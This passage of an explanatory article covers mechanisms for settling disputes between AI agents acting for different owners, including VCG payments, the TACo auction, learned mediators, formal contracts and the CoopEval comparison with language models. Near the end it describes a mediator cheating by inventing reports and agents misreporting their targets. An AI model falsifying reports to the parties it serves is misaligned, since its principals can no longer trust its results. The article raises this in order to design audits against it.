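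With more agents, private deals become difficult, and some agents will wait for others to pay. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* addresses this by charging each agent for the extra loss its report causes the others. Suppose each of the five agents loses the square of its distance from its target, in dollars. The total loss is lowest at the mean, 19.2. Without the last agent, the others would have chosen 16.5. Moving to 19.2 raises their total loss by $29.16, which the last agent pays. If it reported 100, the setting would be 33.2. Its loss would fall from $116.64 to $10.24, but its payment would rise to $1,115.56. These charges make honest reporting each agent's best choice, even though the result is the mean.

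To calculate the charges, the mediator has to know how much money every possible value is worth to each agent, not just each agent's target. The five payments in this example add up to 69.20 dollars, and the mediator generally can't return all of it without giving the agents new reasons to lie. The mean reduces the total loss by only 3.20 dollars compared with the median, so for agents with similar stakes, the payments may cost more than the better result is worth.

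The median can be a poor choice when the stakes differ. If the agent with a target of 10 loses a hundred times as much as the others per squared unit of distance from its target, the median of 20 causes a total loss of 10,180 dollars, while the best value, about 10.4, causes a loss of about 680. Under the payment mechanism, that agent pays about 489 dollars, far less than it would lose if the others chose without it. Groups can still exploit the mechanism by exaggerating together, and an agent without a budget has no influence.

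Some settings have only a few possible values, as with the agents that had to choose a programming language. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) presents an auction called TACo for such cases. Agents take turns selecting the option that is currently best for them. Each selection commits the agent to pay a small amount to every other agent if that option wins. An option therefore becomes more expensive for the agents that keep selecting it and more attractive to the rest. When the selections start to repeat, the auction reduces the size of the payments. It ends when every agent is almost indifferent between the remaining options.

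In the simplest example, the first option costs two agents 10 and 7, and the second costs them 4 and 9. The auction chooses the second option, and the first agent compensates the second. All payments stay within the group. The agents reveal only their selections, so nobody has to know their costs. But they need something they all value and can trade, and somebody still has to list the acceptable options.

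Im and colleagues tested the auction in a simulation where four aircraft approaching the same point traded carbon credits to agree on one of 24 safe orders of arrival. The auction produced the order with the lowest total cost in at least three quarters of 1,000 trials, and in the worst trial the cost was 20.3 per cent above the lowest. The simulated agents always chose what was best at the current step. An agent that planned ahead might select options it didn't want in order to collect larger payments. The order of turns can also affect which option wins.

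### Mediators that learn

The rules above assume that someone can write down the agents' losses. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) instead trains a mediator alongside the agents. At set times, each agent chooses whether to act for itself or to commit, which means letting the mediator act for it. The mediator learns a separate policy for every possible group of committed agents.

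The simplest mediator maximises the total reward of the agents that have committed. This was enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents learned to defect without a mediator but committed about 96 per cent of the time when they had one. The mediator cooperated in 98 per cent of cases when both agents had committed but in only about 1 per cent when just one had, so neither could exploit the other by staying out.

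The simple mediator failed with three agents. In a *public goods game*, each agent can contribute one unit to a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all agents. The mediator contributed on behalf of any two agents that committed, so the third did better by staying out. It gained 4/3 from their contributions, compared with a net gain of 1 if all three contributed.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that commits to the mediator must do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by committing. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on a constraint when the mediator violates it and lowers the weight when the mediator more than satisfies it. In theory, the best constrained mediator contributes only 75 per cent of the time when two agents have committed, which reduces the outsider's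 reward from 4/3 to 1. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time.

The table shows the agents' average reward, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does.

| Public goods game | No mediator | Simple mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, one round | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 agents, one round | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents, one round | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
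| 3 agents, ten rounds, commitment for one round | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 agents, ten rounds, commitment for all ten | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show how much a longer commitment helps. If agents can leave after any round, the mediator has to make every round worthwhile for them. If they commit for the whole game, the rounds only have to be worthwhile on average.

In another test, one agent could sacrifice its own reward so that the other gained more. The simple mediator usually chose the sacrifice because it raised the total, and the agent that would have made it refused to commit. The constrained mediator chose the sacrifice 40 per cent of the time and mutual cooperation 60 per cent. Both agents then committed in more than 98 per cent of cases, and their total reward was 4.35, compared with the 4.5 that a mediator could achieve if both were willing to join. If a mediator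 repeatedly asks the same principal to give way, that principal will probably stop using it, even if every decision improves the combined result.

These games are simple enough that Ivanov and colleagues knew the best policy in advance. In more complex environments, the mediator would also have to find a good outcome, and the researchers left that case to later work.

### Contracts

A contract leaves each agent in control of its own actions but attaches payments to them. In the room, the owners could agree that anyone who runs a machine pays the other 4 for each unit of effort. When both machines are off, heating would initially reduce the heater owner's loss by 4 per unit of effort, so the fee removes her reason to start. The same holds for her neighbour, so both machines stay off and nobody pays the fee. Both machines need meters, though, because a thermometer can't measure how much effort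 each one makes.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022; journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to learning agents. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents under stated conditions, and the contract binds them if all the others accept. The paper proves that when agents can observe everything relevant and enough kinds of contract are available, every equilibrium in which agents act sensibly at each stage maximizes total reward.

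The MOCA algorithm first trains agents to act under many different contracts, then to propose and accept contracts. The tests covered five environments, from the prisoner's dilemma to simulations in which agents share a resource over time. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the original version is limited because the designers fixed the conditions for payment in advance and the agents learned only the amounts.

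The agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain, so a high total can still be divided unfairly. The heater's owner could offer to end the standoff in return for a payment of 39. Her neighbour would accept, because he would lose 43 (4 plus the payment) instead of the 44 he loses in the standoff. If the agents took turns proposing, the gains would be spread more evenly.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared mediators and contracts with repeated play and reputation systems, using six language models in four social dilemmas. Without any of these mechanisms, the models always defected. Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation among capable models, while repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so these mechanisms don't seem to rely on goodwill. However, every game has an outcome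 that all players prefer to mutual defection, so the games are a good test of whether agents would end a standoff, but not of how they would choose between targets of 10 and 30.

### The mediator's authority

A company can impose a mediator on all its agents, but agents with different owners have to join voluntarily. They will do so only if joining is better than staying out. In the room, both owners gain if both agents join.

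If the heater's owner stays out and the mediator keeps the cooler off anyway, she loses only 0.36, compared with 4 if she joins, so she has no reason to join. The mediator could threaten to run the cooler at 20 units, as in the standoff, but a much smaller response is enough. If it runs the cooler at 5 units whenever she stays out, she loses about 4.5 even with her best reply, so joining is slightly better for her. Her neighbour would lose about 13.8 if she stayed out, far less than in the standoff. The constrained mediator that contributed only part of the time worked on the same principle.

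The mediator's response can deter an agent from pushing for its own target only if the agent knows about it beforehand. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, players know the mediator's full plan before they decide whether to join. The plan should also limit how strong the response can be, since a sensor fault can make an honest agent look like one that is still pushing. When agents share a server, refusing further writes to the disputed setting is safer than any retaliation.

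Some disputes should go back to the principals even if a rule could produce a number. In the dispute over servers, for example, a compromise of twelve would break the finance department's budget and still leave the website too slow. The two departments have options that the agents lack, such as raising the budget, accepting a slower site or paying someone to make the software more efficient. A mediator should also ask the principals in the following cases:

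- the agents' instructions don't allow them to give up their targets or spend money on a deal;
- a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse;
- the same dispute keeps returning, which suggests that a target or a sensor is wrong.

While it waits for an answer, the mediator needs a safe temporary value and a deadline. Without a deadline, the agent that prefers the temporary value gains by delaying.

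The mediator can also cheat by inventing reports. Two invented reports of 30 would move the median of the five agents from 20 to 24, just as two extra copies would. If the mediator publishes the reports, each agent can find its own on the list and anyone can work out the median. If the reports are confidential, an independent auditor has to compare them with the result. TACo lets the agents do part of the checking themselves, because everyone can follow the record of offers and payments. A learned mediator is harder to check because its plan is a neural network. An auditor would have to test how it treats many combinations of members, including those in which one agent stays out.

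The mediator's operator should have no stake in the result. A cloud company that charges by the server, for instance, shouldn't decide between ten servers and fourteen, or choose the default that applies when the two departments can't agree.
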